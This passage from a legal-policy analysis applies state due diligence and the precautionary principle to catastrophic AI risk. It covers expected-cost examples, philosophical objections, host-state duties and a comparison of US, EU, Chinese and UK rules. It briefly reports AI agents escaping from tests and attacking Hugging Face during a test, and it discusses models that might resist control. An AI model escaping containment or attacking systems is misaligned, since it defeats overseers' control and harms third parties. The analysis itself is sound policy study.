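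A government that prefers the lower average should usually want the test too. It would get the same 1% figure by giving the alarmed camp one-eleventh of the weight and the unworried camp the rest. With those weights, the test cuts its expected cost from 1 to about 0.27, so the test is worth up to 0.73. Two governments can therefore agree to fund research even if they average the experts' estimates differently and so disagree about the safeguard.

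The research has to be accurate enough to change the decision, though. Suppose a test is right only 80% of the time and its result supports the unworried camp. A government that began with even odds must still assign a 20% chance to the alarmed camp being right, which leaves an expected harm of 2.08. It would adopt the safeguard anyway, so the test would not be useful. A test that is right 90% of the time would be worth about 0.46.

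No court uses a formula like this. The Court asked for a combined assessment of probability and severity, but it did not put a monetary value on human lives or say how to average experts' estimates. The example also assumes that safeguards are fully effective, which real ones are not. It shows what follows from each assumption, and a judge could reject any of them.

It also leaves out who suffers the harm. If two-thirds of the harm would fall abroad, a host state that counted only its own losses would put the expected harm at about 1.7 and refuse the safeguard even on the higher average. The duty to prevent exists partly to stop governments from ignoring harm abroad.

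The calculation assumes that a government cares only about averages, but many people think it should give extra weight to the worst outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) compares two possible reasons for doing so. One is ambiguity-aversion, a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities. The other is risk-avoidance, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. It argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If so, the neighbour's argument is weaker, because a catastrophe's severity would justify extra care but the experts' disagreement would add nothing by itself.

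### Sunstein's objection

A demand for more diligence can easily become a demand for more restriction. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues that a strong precautionary principle cannot justify more restriction, because it forbids "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If precaution forbids any step that might lead to serious harm, it forbids a country from halting AI training as well as from continuing it, because a halt might delay useful medicines or drive developers to a country with weaker rules.

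Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, notice dangers that come easily to mind, and forget that regulation has side effects. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. This last criticism fairly applies to some arguments about human extinction. But Sunstein compares sensible precautions to insurance and accepts that it can be worth spending money to guard against a small chance of disaster.

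His objection barely weakens the minimum standard in the 2011 holding. Although a government cannot avoid every risk, it can take every plausible one into account by examining the dangers of action alongside those of inaction. In paragraphs 285 and 286 of the climate opinion, the Court also recognised that a protective measure might itself threaten another state, told governments to use technologies that pose further risks "with prudence and caution", and accepted that cost may be crucial in deciding what to expect of a state.

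The argument for a higher standard is easier to challenge. If a higher standard means that the host state must restrict AI more tightly the more experts' estimates diverge, Sunstein can object that this ignores the risks of restriction. The neighbouring state can avoid this objection by asking the host state to compare all the risks more carefully, but it then gives up the claim that disagreement by itself requires tighter restrictions.

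### Gardiner's and Steel's narrower principles

Philosophers have tried to defend a precautionary principle that recommends particular measures. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of a book by Daniel Steel, describes the dilemma they face. A weak version of the principle makes only claims that nobody would deny, and a strong version rules out the measures it recommends.

Stephen Gardiner's answer, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), uses a rule called maximin. As Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, explains it, a person who follows the rule identifies the worst possible outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The political philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous, did not think it suitable for most choices under uncertainty. Gardiner therefore applies it only when four conditions hold:

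- The decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities, or good reason to discount what they have.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

For catastrophic AI risk, the hardest of Gardiner's conditions to meet is that decision-makers care little about the gains they would give up. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases cares a great deal about what a halt to training would sacrifice, so that person has no reason under Gardiner's principle to support a halt. The condition is easier to meet for an inexpensive safety test, which sacrifices much less. Sceptics will also deny that the feared outcomes are realistic, as Gardiner's last condition requires. In law, the requirement of plausible indications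 serves the same purpose as that condition.

*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution, citing the varied precautionary practices of navigators. This criticism is a bigger problem for philosophers who want a general principle than for lawyers, because due diligence has always varied with the circumstances.

Steel's 2015 book allows for several versions of the precautionary principle, each specifying how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence must be and what precaution to take. One version would restrict an activity if it could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Steel also requires the precaution to be proportionate. The version must not forbid the precaution it recommends, and among the precautions that pass this test, a government should prefer those with lower costs.

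Steel's test can distinguish between AI measures. A halt would delay medicines, which is a real harm but probably not a catastrophe of the kind the principle covers. But if a halt in careful countries would let a reckless military power take the lead, someone could describe a plausible route from the halt to a catastrophe, and the same version of the principle would forbid the halt it had recommended. Experts also disagree about whether that route is plausible. A rule requiring developers to secure their tests would pass much more easily, because it is hard to see how it could cause a catastrophe.

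The philosopher Martin Peterson argued that certain precise versions of precaution conflict with other reasonable rules for making choices. His argument assumed that people can always compare how likely two outcomes are, but AI specialists disagree about such comparisons. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* drops this assumption and suggests that it may not be the most important one. A defender of precaution therefore cannot answer such objections simply by saying that they assume more knowledge about AI than anyone has.

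Gardiner's and Steel's principles both give guidance where the strong principle fails, but neither requires stricter measures merely because experts disagree more. The neighbour would still have to defend each measure by comparing it with the alternatives.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Another problem with the neighbour's use of severity is that anyone could justify almost any restriction by describing a large enough disaster. If the harm in the worked example were 100 million units instead of 100, a probability of one in ten million would produce an expected harm of 10, five times the cost of the safeguard.

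In *Somin and Lambert on the Responsible Use of the Precautionary Principle*, Kiesling compares precaution to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, however small its probability. She also reports law professor Ilya Somin's complaint that people tend to apply the precautionary principle to whichever danger they choose. Somin wants environmentalists to also apply it to the consequences of their own policies.

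The best reply comes from the collider case, in which the German Constitutional Court said that a danger must be plausible before its size counts. Moreover, while an unrestricted AI might destroy humanity, it might also help people survive some other disaster, and nobody can measure two such remote possibilities well enough to say which is larger.

The neighbour can add that the case for precaution on AI does not depend on this kind of argument. Even the sceptical forecasters' median estimates were above one in a thousand, and governments regulate dangers less likely than that. The point is reasonable, but small numbers in surveys need careful reading, because a sceptic who writes 0.1% may have calculated it or may only be unwilling to write zero.

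### Manufactured doubt and alarm

Any rule that attaches legal consequences to disagreement gives people a reason to create it. If disagreement lowered the standard of care, a developer that disliked regulation could pay for research that prolonged a dispute. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product", and tobacco companies used this strategy for decades, as Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway recount in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010).

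If disagreement raised the standard of care, people who wanted restrictions would have a reason to exaggerate. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who invoke precaution against American competitors that rely more on genetically modified crops. A leading AI company could have a similar reason to encourage alarm.

The choice of average affects which kind of manipulation works best. In the worked example, suppose the unworried camp lowers its estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls from 1% to 0.1%. A single estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, however many other experts said 10%. If the alarmed camp instead raises its estimate from 10% to 40%, the arithmetic mean rises from 5.05% to 20.05%, while the geometric mean rises only from 1% to 2%. If a government announced its formula in advance, lobbyists would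 know which experts to recruit.

The minimum duty in the 2011 holding is harder to manipulate. A government must still examine a plausible warning when others manufacture doubt about it, and manufactured alarm can at most oblige it to examine a weak warning, which usually takes few resources. Asking who paid for the work would help a court only partly, because a well-funded campaign can use sincere researchers as cover.

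Doubt also helps the host state because the claimant normally bears the burden of proof. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, wonders whether the Court signalled a possible change to this rule in its climate opinion. The Court said that a state which stays outside the climate treaties and does not cooperate in an equivalent way must itself show that its policies comply with customary law. A similar rule for AI would give host states and developers a reason to resolve doubts quickly. But the Court relied on detailed treaties that nearly all states have joined, and no AI treaty could yet serve as a similar benchmark.

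### A different kind of diligence

Disagreement may change where the host should direct its effort, as well as how much diligence it owes. The Court distinguished measures that prevent harm from procedural steps such as assessing risks and consulting other states, and it treated both as parts of due diligence. Verfassungsblog quotes the law of the sea tribunal's remark that procedural obligations may be "of equal or even greater importance" than the substantive standards. Even if expert disagreement reduces the restrictions a host must impose, the host does not necessarily owe less diligence overall.

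When science has established a danger, another study often adds little, and a diligent government should mostly act on what it knows. Good evidence is more valuable if specialists disagree about whether the danger exists, and a permanent restriction is then harder to justify. The duty in paragraph 283 to pursue scientific information fits this reasoning, as does the International Law Commission's commentary, which Cheigh summarises as requiring a state to make reasonable efforts to inform itself and to take appropriate measures in good time.

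Inquiry takes time, however, and the harm could happen before the results arrive. Suppose that the risk in the worked example is spread evenly over ten years, that the safeguard costs 0.2 a year, that the government can cancel it at any time, and that the free test takes a year. A government that uses the arithmetic mean has three main options:

| Policy | Approximate expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the safeguard for all ten years | 2 |
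| Wait a year without protection, then follow the test | 1.45 |
| Pay for protection during the test, then follow the test | 1.15 |

Temporary protection combined with research costs the least, but this depends on the government being able to cancel the safeguard. A safeguard that committed it for all ten years would cost 2 whatever the test showed. A government that used the 1% average would still want the test, but it would go without protection in the meantime because it would expect a year's exposure to cost only 0.1. The two governments would therefore disagree only about whether to have protection during that year.

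This gives the neighbour a better argument than claiming that disagreement calls for ever tighter restrictions. The neighbour can ask the host to investigate seriously and to take measures that the host can withdraw if the evidence is reassuring. The trade rule on provisional measures, which Japan invoked in a dispute over apples, is a partial model.

Research into a risk can itself cause harm. Japan defended its experimental tuna fishing as a way to learn about the stock, but the experiment also killed fish. The most direct way to find out whether a more capable AI model would resist control is to build one and test it, but doing so might cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. Research on existing models is safer but provides less evidence about future ones. The Court's call for prudence with risky technologies would also apply to the research.

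A government can also use research as an excuse for delay, because it can always ask for one more study. It would have a stronger defence if it said in advance what it was trying to find out, when it would decide, and which results would change its policy. It could also ask both camps of experts to agree beforehand on what would count against their views, because otherwise a study may settle as little as the forecasters' debates did.

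Reversing a policy may not undo its effects, either. A government can repeal a ban on training, but by then researchers may have moved abroad and rivals may have overtaken the country's companies. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, so a host state that allows the release while experts still disagree cannot undo it in response to later evidence.

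## What host states would have to do, and what they do now

Even if a host state accepted that precaution applies to AI and that the warning about loss of control is a plausible indication of risk, it would still have to turn a general duty into laws, inspections and budgets. No court has explained how to do this for AI. But the seabed and climate opinions describe in some detail how a diligent government supervises a risky private industry, and most of that description would suit AI developers as well as mining companies.

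### What the duty would require

A host state would need information before it could choose sensible measures. In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice accepted that a government may use general procedures to assess many similar activities together, but thought it important to assess "particularly significant" projects individually. A host state could likewise conduct an annual review of the risks common to all frontier models and assess each unusually large training run separately.

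Each state decides what its assessments contain, although it must consider the size of the project and the harm the project is likely to do. The timing of an assessment would matter more for AI than for most factories. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an assessment just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. A careful government would want one assessment before training and another before any test that gives a model access to tools or networks.

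Developers hold most of the relevant information. Druzin and colleagues cite Judge Weeramantry, who argued in a 1995 dissent on French nuclear tests that the party causing a threat may hold much of the information about it, and that this justifies making that party prove the activity safe. A host state can address the same problem less drastically by requiring developers to report planned training runs, safety test results and serious incidents, and by giving inspectors the right to check the reports.

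In 2011, ITLOS's Chamber said a sponsoring state had to adopt laws and administrative measures, which could include machinery for "active supervision" of the company. A contract between the government and the company was not enough, because other parties could not rely on it against the state and outsiders would struggle to verify an agreement that nobody had to publish. The Chamber also relied on the wording of the seabed treaty, which specifically calls for laws and regulations, so this part of the opinion doesn't automatically apply to AI. But the Chamber thought it "inherent" in due diligence that a state makes the company's obligations enforceable, and the International Court of Justice included legislation and enforcement in the customary duty. A host state that relied only on developers' promises would therefore be in a weak position.

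A sponsor's laws also had to cover the company's obligations after it finished exploring. The equivalent for AI would be duties that continue after training. A developer would have to watch for misuse and protect the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model.

The International Court of Justice expects states to use readily available technology that can address a risk. For AI, this probably covers isolating test systems from the internet, recording what agents do and restricting access to model weights. A state can't owe its neighbours a reliable check on what goals a model has learned, because nobody has invented one, but it could fund the research. International standards also count, even if they aren't binding. A court could treat a technical standard or a common safety practice as evidence of what careful governments require.

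The Chamber added that national measures "may not be appropriate in perpetuity" and that states should keep them under review. AI rules can become outdated within a year or two. For example, a law that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power will miss a dangerous model that a developer later trains with less.

Finally, a host may have to notify other states and consult them in good faith. The International Court of Justice requires this if a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the state cannot choose the right measures without consultation. Hosts would probably resist this part of the duty most, because the states at risk could include every country, and no government would want to reveal how its companies build a valuable model. A host could still share what it had learned about the dangers without revealing the methods.

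### What limits the measures

Principle 15 calls only for cost-effective measures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a host state has three options:

| Option | Cost per year | Share of the risk it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | $100 million | 30% |
| Independent testing in secure facilities | $300 million | 60% |
| Halt to training | $20 billion | 90% |

Testing in secure facilities is the cost-effective choice if the government aims to halve the risk, but only the halt would cut it by four-fifths. The government has to choose between those aims on grounds other than cost-effectiveness.

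The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) treats the choice of how much safety to require as political. This makes sense when a government regulates its own people's food. It is less convincing if the danger falls partly on foreigners who have no vote and the standard of care is objective. A host state may aim for more safety than the law demands, but it can't choose a level so low that its duty of due diligence requires nothing.

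The Commission wrote its guidelines for European policy, so they don't bind other states. They are still useful here because they set out how to keep precaution within limits. A precautionary measure should be:

- proportional to the chosen level of protection
- free of discrimination
- consistent with measures the authorities have already taken in similar areas
- based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting
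- open to review in the light of new science
- capable of assigning someone the job of producing the missing evidence

Proportionality requires a government to consider less restrictive alternatives, such as tighter controls or provisional limits. The Commission thought a total ban would be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. If the danger is that terrorists could use a model to design a pathogen, keeping its weights secret and restricting what users can ask might be enough. If a developer can't contain the model even during tests, the government may have to stop the training.

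A government also has to look beyond the immediate effects. The Commission noted that some harms appear 10 or 20 years after exposure, when it is too late to reduce the risk. For AI, exposure might occur when a model's weights are published.

Requiring consistency is a good test of AI policy because it allows comparison with better understood dangers. A government that licenses laboratories to handle dangerous pathogens would have to explain why an AI model that can help design such a pathogen needs no supervision. The same test would restrain a government that wanted to regulate every chatbot as strictly as a nuclear reactor.

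Segnana explains that EU authorities may require a producer to prove that its product is not dangerous, but must decide this case by case. They already require such proof for medicines and pesticides. A host state could reasonably require it for a model that had shown dangerous abilities in testing, without requiring it for all software.

Article 5.7 of the WTO's food safety agreement, which Japan invoked over apples, also obliges a government to look for more evidence and review its measure within a reasonable time. The Commission says this time depends on how fast the science develops, so a provisional measure can last for years if the research is slow. But it does not accept tight budgets or political priorities as excuses for excessive delay. In a 1999 dispute over Japan's tests on imported fruit, the WTO Appellate Body held that about four years was too long, because Japan could have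 collected the additional evidence fairly easily.

Article 5.7 applies only to governments that adopt restrictions, so it gives other governments no reason to look for evidence. Under the climate opinion, however, a state has a duty to pursue scientific information whether or not it has restricted anything.

### The economic case against precaution in AI

Critics argue that precaution would do society more harm than good. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin make this case in a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank (ITIF 2019, quoted in Druzin and colleagues). They object to AI policies aimed at "hypothetical worst-case scenarios" and warn of lost economic growth, competitive advantage and social progress. They don't reject all regulation, but they think precaution creates unnecessary barriers, because people exaggerate the dangers or overlook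 existing rules that could deal with them.

The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, bases its case on opportunity cost. A developer that spends more of a limited budget on complying with rules has less for research. As a result, a medicine could go undiscovered, a loss that is easy to overlook because nobody knows what they missed.

The International Center for Law & Economics emphasises that a government that waits can still regulate later, when it knows more. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open "option value". The Center says governments should intervene only to correct demonstrated market failures, and only if the benefits exceed the costs.

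This argument is strong for mistakes that a government can correct later, but much weaker for a catastrophe, which could remove the chance to act at all. A regulator also learns little by waiting unless someone collects the information, so even a government that accepts the argument has a reason to require tests and incident reports. A developer also doesn't bear the full cost of harm that its model does to people abroad, which is a recognised kind of market failure. The Center could answer that nobody has demonstrated this harm, but that is part of what the experts disagree about.

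Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (2026) reports mixed evidence from the EU's regulation of technology. Research shows more consistently that uncertainty about regulation discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. A clear and stable duty might therefore do less economic damage than years of argument over whether to have one. But precautionary rules also create uncertainty because they change with the science, especially if the government has not announced when it will review them.

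The Center also wants AI rules to be open to periodic review and to include sunset provisions, under which a rule expires unless it is renewed. The European Commission would instead keep a precautionary measure as long as the science remains incomplete and the risk too high. If a legislature is deadlocked, a sunset provision would end the protection even if the danger had not changed.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, looks for a middle course by comparing the expected losses from misjudging a technology in either direction. If neither loss is clearly larger, the best policy is to "wait-and-monitor". Regulators can do this with a sandbox, which lets firms test a product for a limited time and on a limited scale. However, Kaivanto thinks sandboxes are poorly suited to foundation models, which have so many uses that nobody can credibly identify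 the losses from misjudging them. A regulator that wanted to wait and monitor would have to watch the developer and the whole model, which is close to what precautionary diligence would require.

The economic case matters more to which measures a host state owes than to whether it owes any. It is a serious objection to a halt but a weak objection to requiring secure testing or incident reports.

### Why a capable state owes more

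In paragraph 161 of the 2011 opinion, the Chamber accepted that precaution may require more of developed states than of developing ones, because Principle 15 refers to states' capabilities. In paragraph 162, it called that distinction broad and imprecise, and said the difference depends on "the level of scientific knowledge and technical capability" that a state has in the relevant field. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in paragraphs 290 to 292 of the climate opinion. A state owes more as its capacity grows, and the label "developed" or "developing" does not by itself determine what it owes.

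Although China describes itself as a developing country, a court would look at its ability to understand and control AI, which is far greater than that of many richer countries. Even if the expertise belongs to its companies, a host state can require them to share what they know and can hire its own specialists.

A small, rich country that hosts foreign companies' data centres but has hardly any officials who can evaluate a model would have a better excuse. The International Court of Justice expects states to share technical knowledge, so it could ask a more experienced government for help. The country would be harder to excuse if it had attracted the data centres by promising not to regulate them.

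The 2011 Chamber held that the general rules on sponsors' responsibilities apply equally to rich and poor states, because otherwise mining companies might set up subsidiaries in sponsoring states "of convenience" to escape stricter controls. This is also a partial answer to the argument that regulation drives AI developers abroad, because companies gain less by moving if every host state owes at least a basic level of diligence.

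Due diligence requires more of more capable states, so building an expert AI institute raises the standard a government can be held to. A government may therefore hope to owe less by staying ignorant, though the duty to pursue scientific information limits this advantage.

One host's good practice might also raise the standard for the others. Older mining regulations required only the best available technology, while newer ones required "best environmental practices". The Chamber interpreted the older regulations in light of the newer ones, and it did not lower the standard for states with fewer capabilities. By analogy, if several hosts required independent testing before release, another host might have to explain why it did not.

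### What host states do now

The main measures that governments had adopted by September 2026 differ in whether they produce information about catastrophic risk, whether they bind developers and who checks compliance:

| Measure | Information about catastrophic risk | Binding on developers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal testing | Some, from tests by agreement | No | Government testers, with the developer's consent |
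| White House accord | Possibly, from audits | No | Outside auditors and company boards |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, from safety plans, risk summaries and incident reports | Yes, since January 2026 | State emergency office and attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from safety plans and incident reports | Yes, from January 2027 | State office and attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from model evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports | Yes | The European Commission's AI Office |
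| China's generative AI rules | Little, since they mainly concern content | Yes, for services offered to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| UK testing | Yes, from the government's own tests | No | AI Security Institute, with the developer's consent |

American federal policy has become less demanding. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Late that year, Trump signed an order against "burdensome" state AI laws, as Brookings reports. In its legislative framework of March 2026, his administration favours a single federal baseline. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, prefers this to 50 competing regimes, but thinks the framework leaves important gaps.

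International law treats the United States as one state, so California's laws count towards US due diligence. A good federal law could meet the duty better than a patchwork of state laws. But if the federal government overrode state laws that produce information about catastrophic risk and put nothing in their place, it would weaken the argument that the United States has met its duty.

Among US laws, California's SB 53 comes closest to meeting the duty. The largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk and must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, a danger that rules on released products miss. The law's main weakness is that it requires no independent audit, so the state relies heavily on developers' own reports. The maximum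 penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for companies of this size. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois's AI laws in force at the start of 2026 dealt with matters such as hiring discrimination and AI therapy, so they did not give the state this kind of information.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as a plan for the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the 2011 Chamber refused to accept even a binding contract as a substitute for legislation, so the accord could not meet the duty by itself. It could still help if the auditors are independent and publish what they find, since the Chamber was partly concerned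 that outsiders could not verify a private arrangement.

A court would probably not find that the United States had disregarded the risk. It would have more reason to doubt that the country had adequately accounted for the risk, which is the stricter test the full tribunal adopted in 2024. As of September 2026, no federal statute on frontier AI allowed officials to inspect a developer without its consent or stop a dangerous training run.

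The EU has the most complete system of the four. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The voluntary code of practice that helps them comply lists loss of control among those risks, although Druzin and colleagues criticise the Act for not directly confronting the risk of extinction. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

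The Act has two important gaps. It excludes military uses, and it may not cover models that developers keep for their own research, because it applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. The EU hosts few frontier developers, so much of what it learns concerns American models. The United States still has its own duty, but the two could share the information.

China has binding rules and an authority that can keep a service off the market. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion, but they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. The assessments mostly concern political and other prohibited content. A non-binding government framework from 2025 discusses loss of human control, so China could hardly claim to be unaware of the warning. It would find it harder to show a court that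 its officials use their powers to investigate that danger. They may do so in private, but a neighbouring state would have no way of knowing.

The United Kingdom has the opposite problem, doing well on inquiry but poorly on the legislation and enforcement that the International Court of Justice also expects. Its AI Security Institute employs specialists who test frontier models for dangerous abilities and publish many of their findings. But the institute can't compel a developer to give it access or to delay a release, and the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

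### Three states with the same evidence

Three hypothetical states each have one frontier developer, ample money and a competent civil service. Their governments receive the same file. It contains reports of AI agents escaping from tests, experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranging from almost zero to more than 50%, and an international review recording that specialists disagree about loss of control. The first government ignores the file, the second investigates and requires safeguards, and the third bans the training of frontier models. In this example, a court has jurisdiction over any dispute that follows.

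The inactive government is waiting for the experts to agree before it acts. A neighbouring state sues, although no harm has occurred. The neighbour can show that the government received plausible indications of risk, had the means to examine them and did nothing. The Chamber ruled out this conduct in 2011, and expert disagreement is no defence to it.

The inactive state's best argument is that a state cannot breach a duty to prevent harm until harm occurs. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. But the Chamber said in 2011 that customary law can hold a state liable for failing to meet an obligation even if no material damage results. The neighbour could avoid much of this dispute by complaining that the inactive state failed to assess the risk. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa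 Rica had breached its duty to assess the effects of a new road along the Nicaraguan border, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. The neighbour could probably obtain a declaration that the inactive state broke the law, and perhaps an order to assess the risk, but not compensation for damage that had not happened.

The case would be harder to decide if the government had studied the file carefully and then chosen to do nothing, which the European Commission accepts can be a legitimate response to an uncertain risk. The court would ask for the government's reasons. The government might justify refusing to halt training by citing the sceptical experts and the cost. It would struggle to explain why it had not even required its developer to secure its tests after agents had escaped from some of them.

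The investigating government appoints specialists from both camps and passes a law within a year. The law requires its developer to register large training runs, assess the risks before each one, test its models in secure facilities and report incidents within three days. Inspectors can suspend a run, and the government reviews the law every year. The neighbour sues anyway, arguing that only a ban would make its people safe.

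The neighbour would probably lose. The 2011 Chamber left policy choices to the state, as long as its measures are "reasonably appropriate" and not arbitrary. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that most experts do not think the precautionary principle calls for specific measures such as bans. The neighbour would do better to look for ways the state failed to enforce its law. The law would not protect the state if inspectors never visited the developer, or if the government ignored a new incident at its annual review. The government might also have failed to notify and consult its neighbours.

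If a catastrophe happened despite real diligence, the investigating state's neighbours might have no claim against it. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber noticed a similar gap in the seabed mining rules, where a company might be unable to pay for all the damage even though the state sponsoring it had done everything required. The Chamber suggested that the International Seabed Authority consider a trust fund. No fund could compensate for mass death, but host states could create one for AI, financed by developers.

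If the banning government enforces the ban, it has no reason to fear the neighbour's claim, but a trading partner whose companies had contracts to use the developer's models could still bring one. The partner can argue that the ban is disproportionate without showing that the sceptical experts are right. The United Kingdom lost on that ground over the English part of its sandeel closure.

The result would depend on the applicable trade agreement and the government's reasons. A temporary ban on the largest training runs might be upheld if the government had considered secure testing, explained why it was not enough, and kept funding research on existing models. A permanent ban would be harder to defend if the government had not compared alternatives or planned a review. The government could argue that some harms are irreversible, but it would still have to show how the banned training could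 cause them.

The ban could also fail if the developer moved its staff and computers to the inactive state and trained the same model there without supervision. The banning state would have met its duty at home, but its people would be no safer. The International Court of Justice held that states must make good-faith efforts towards collective action on climate change. If the same applied to AI, the banning state would also have to seek common rules with the other two.
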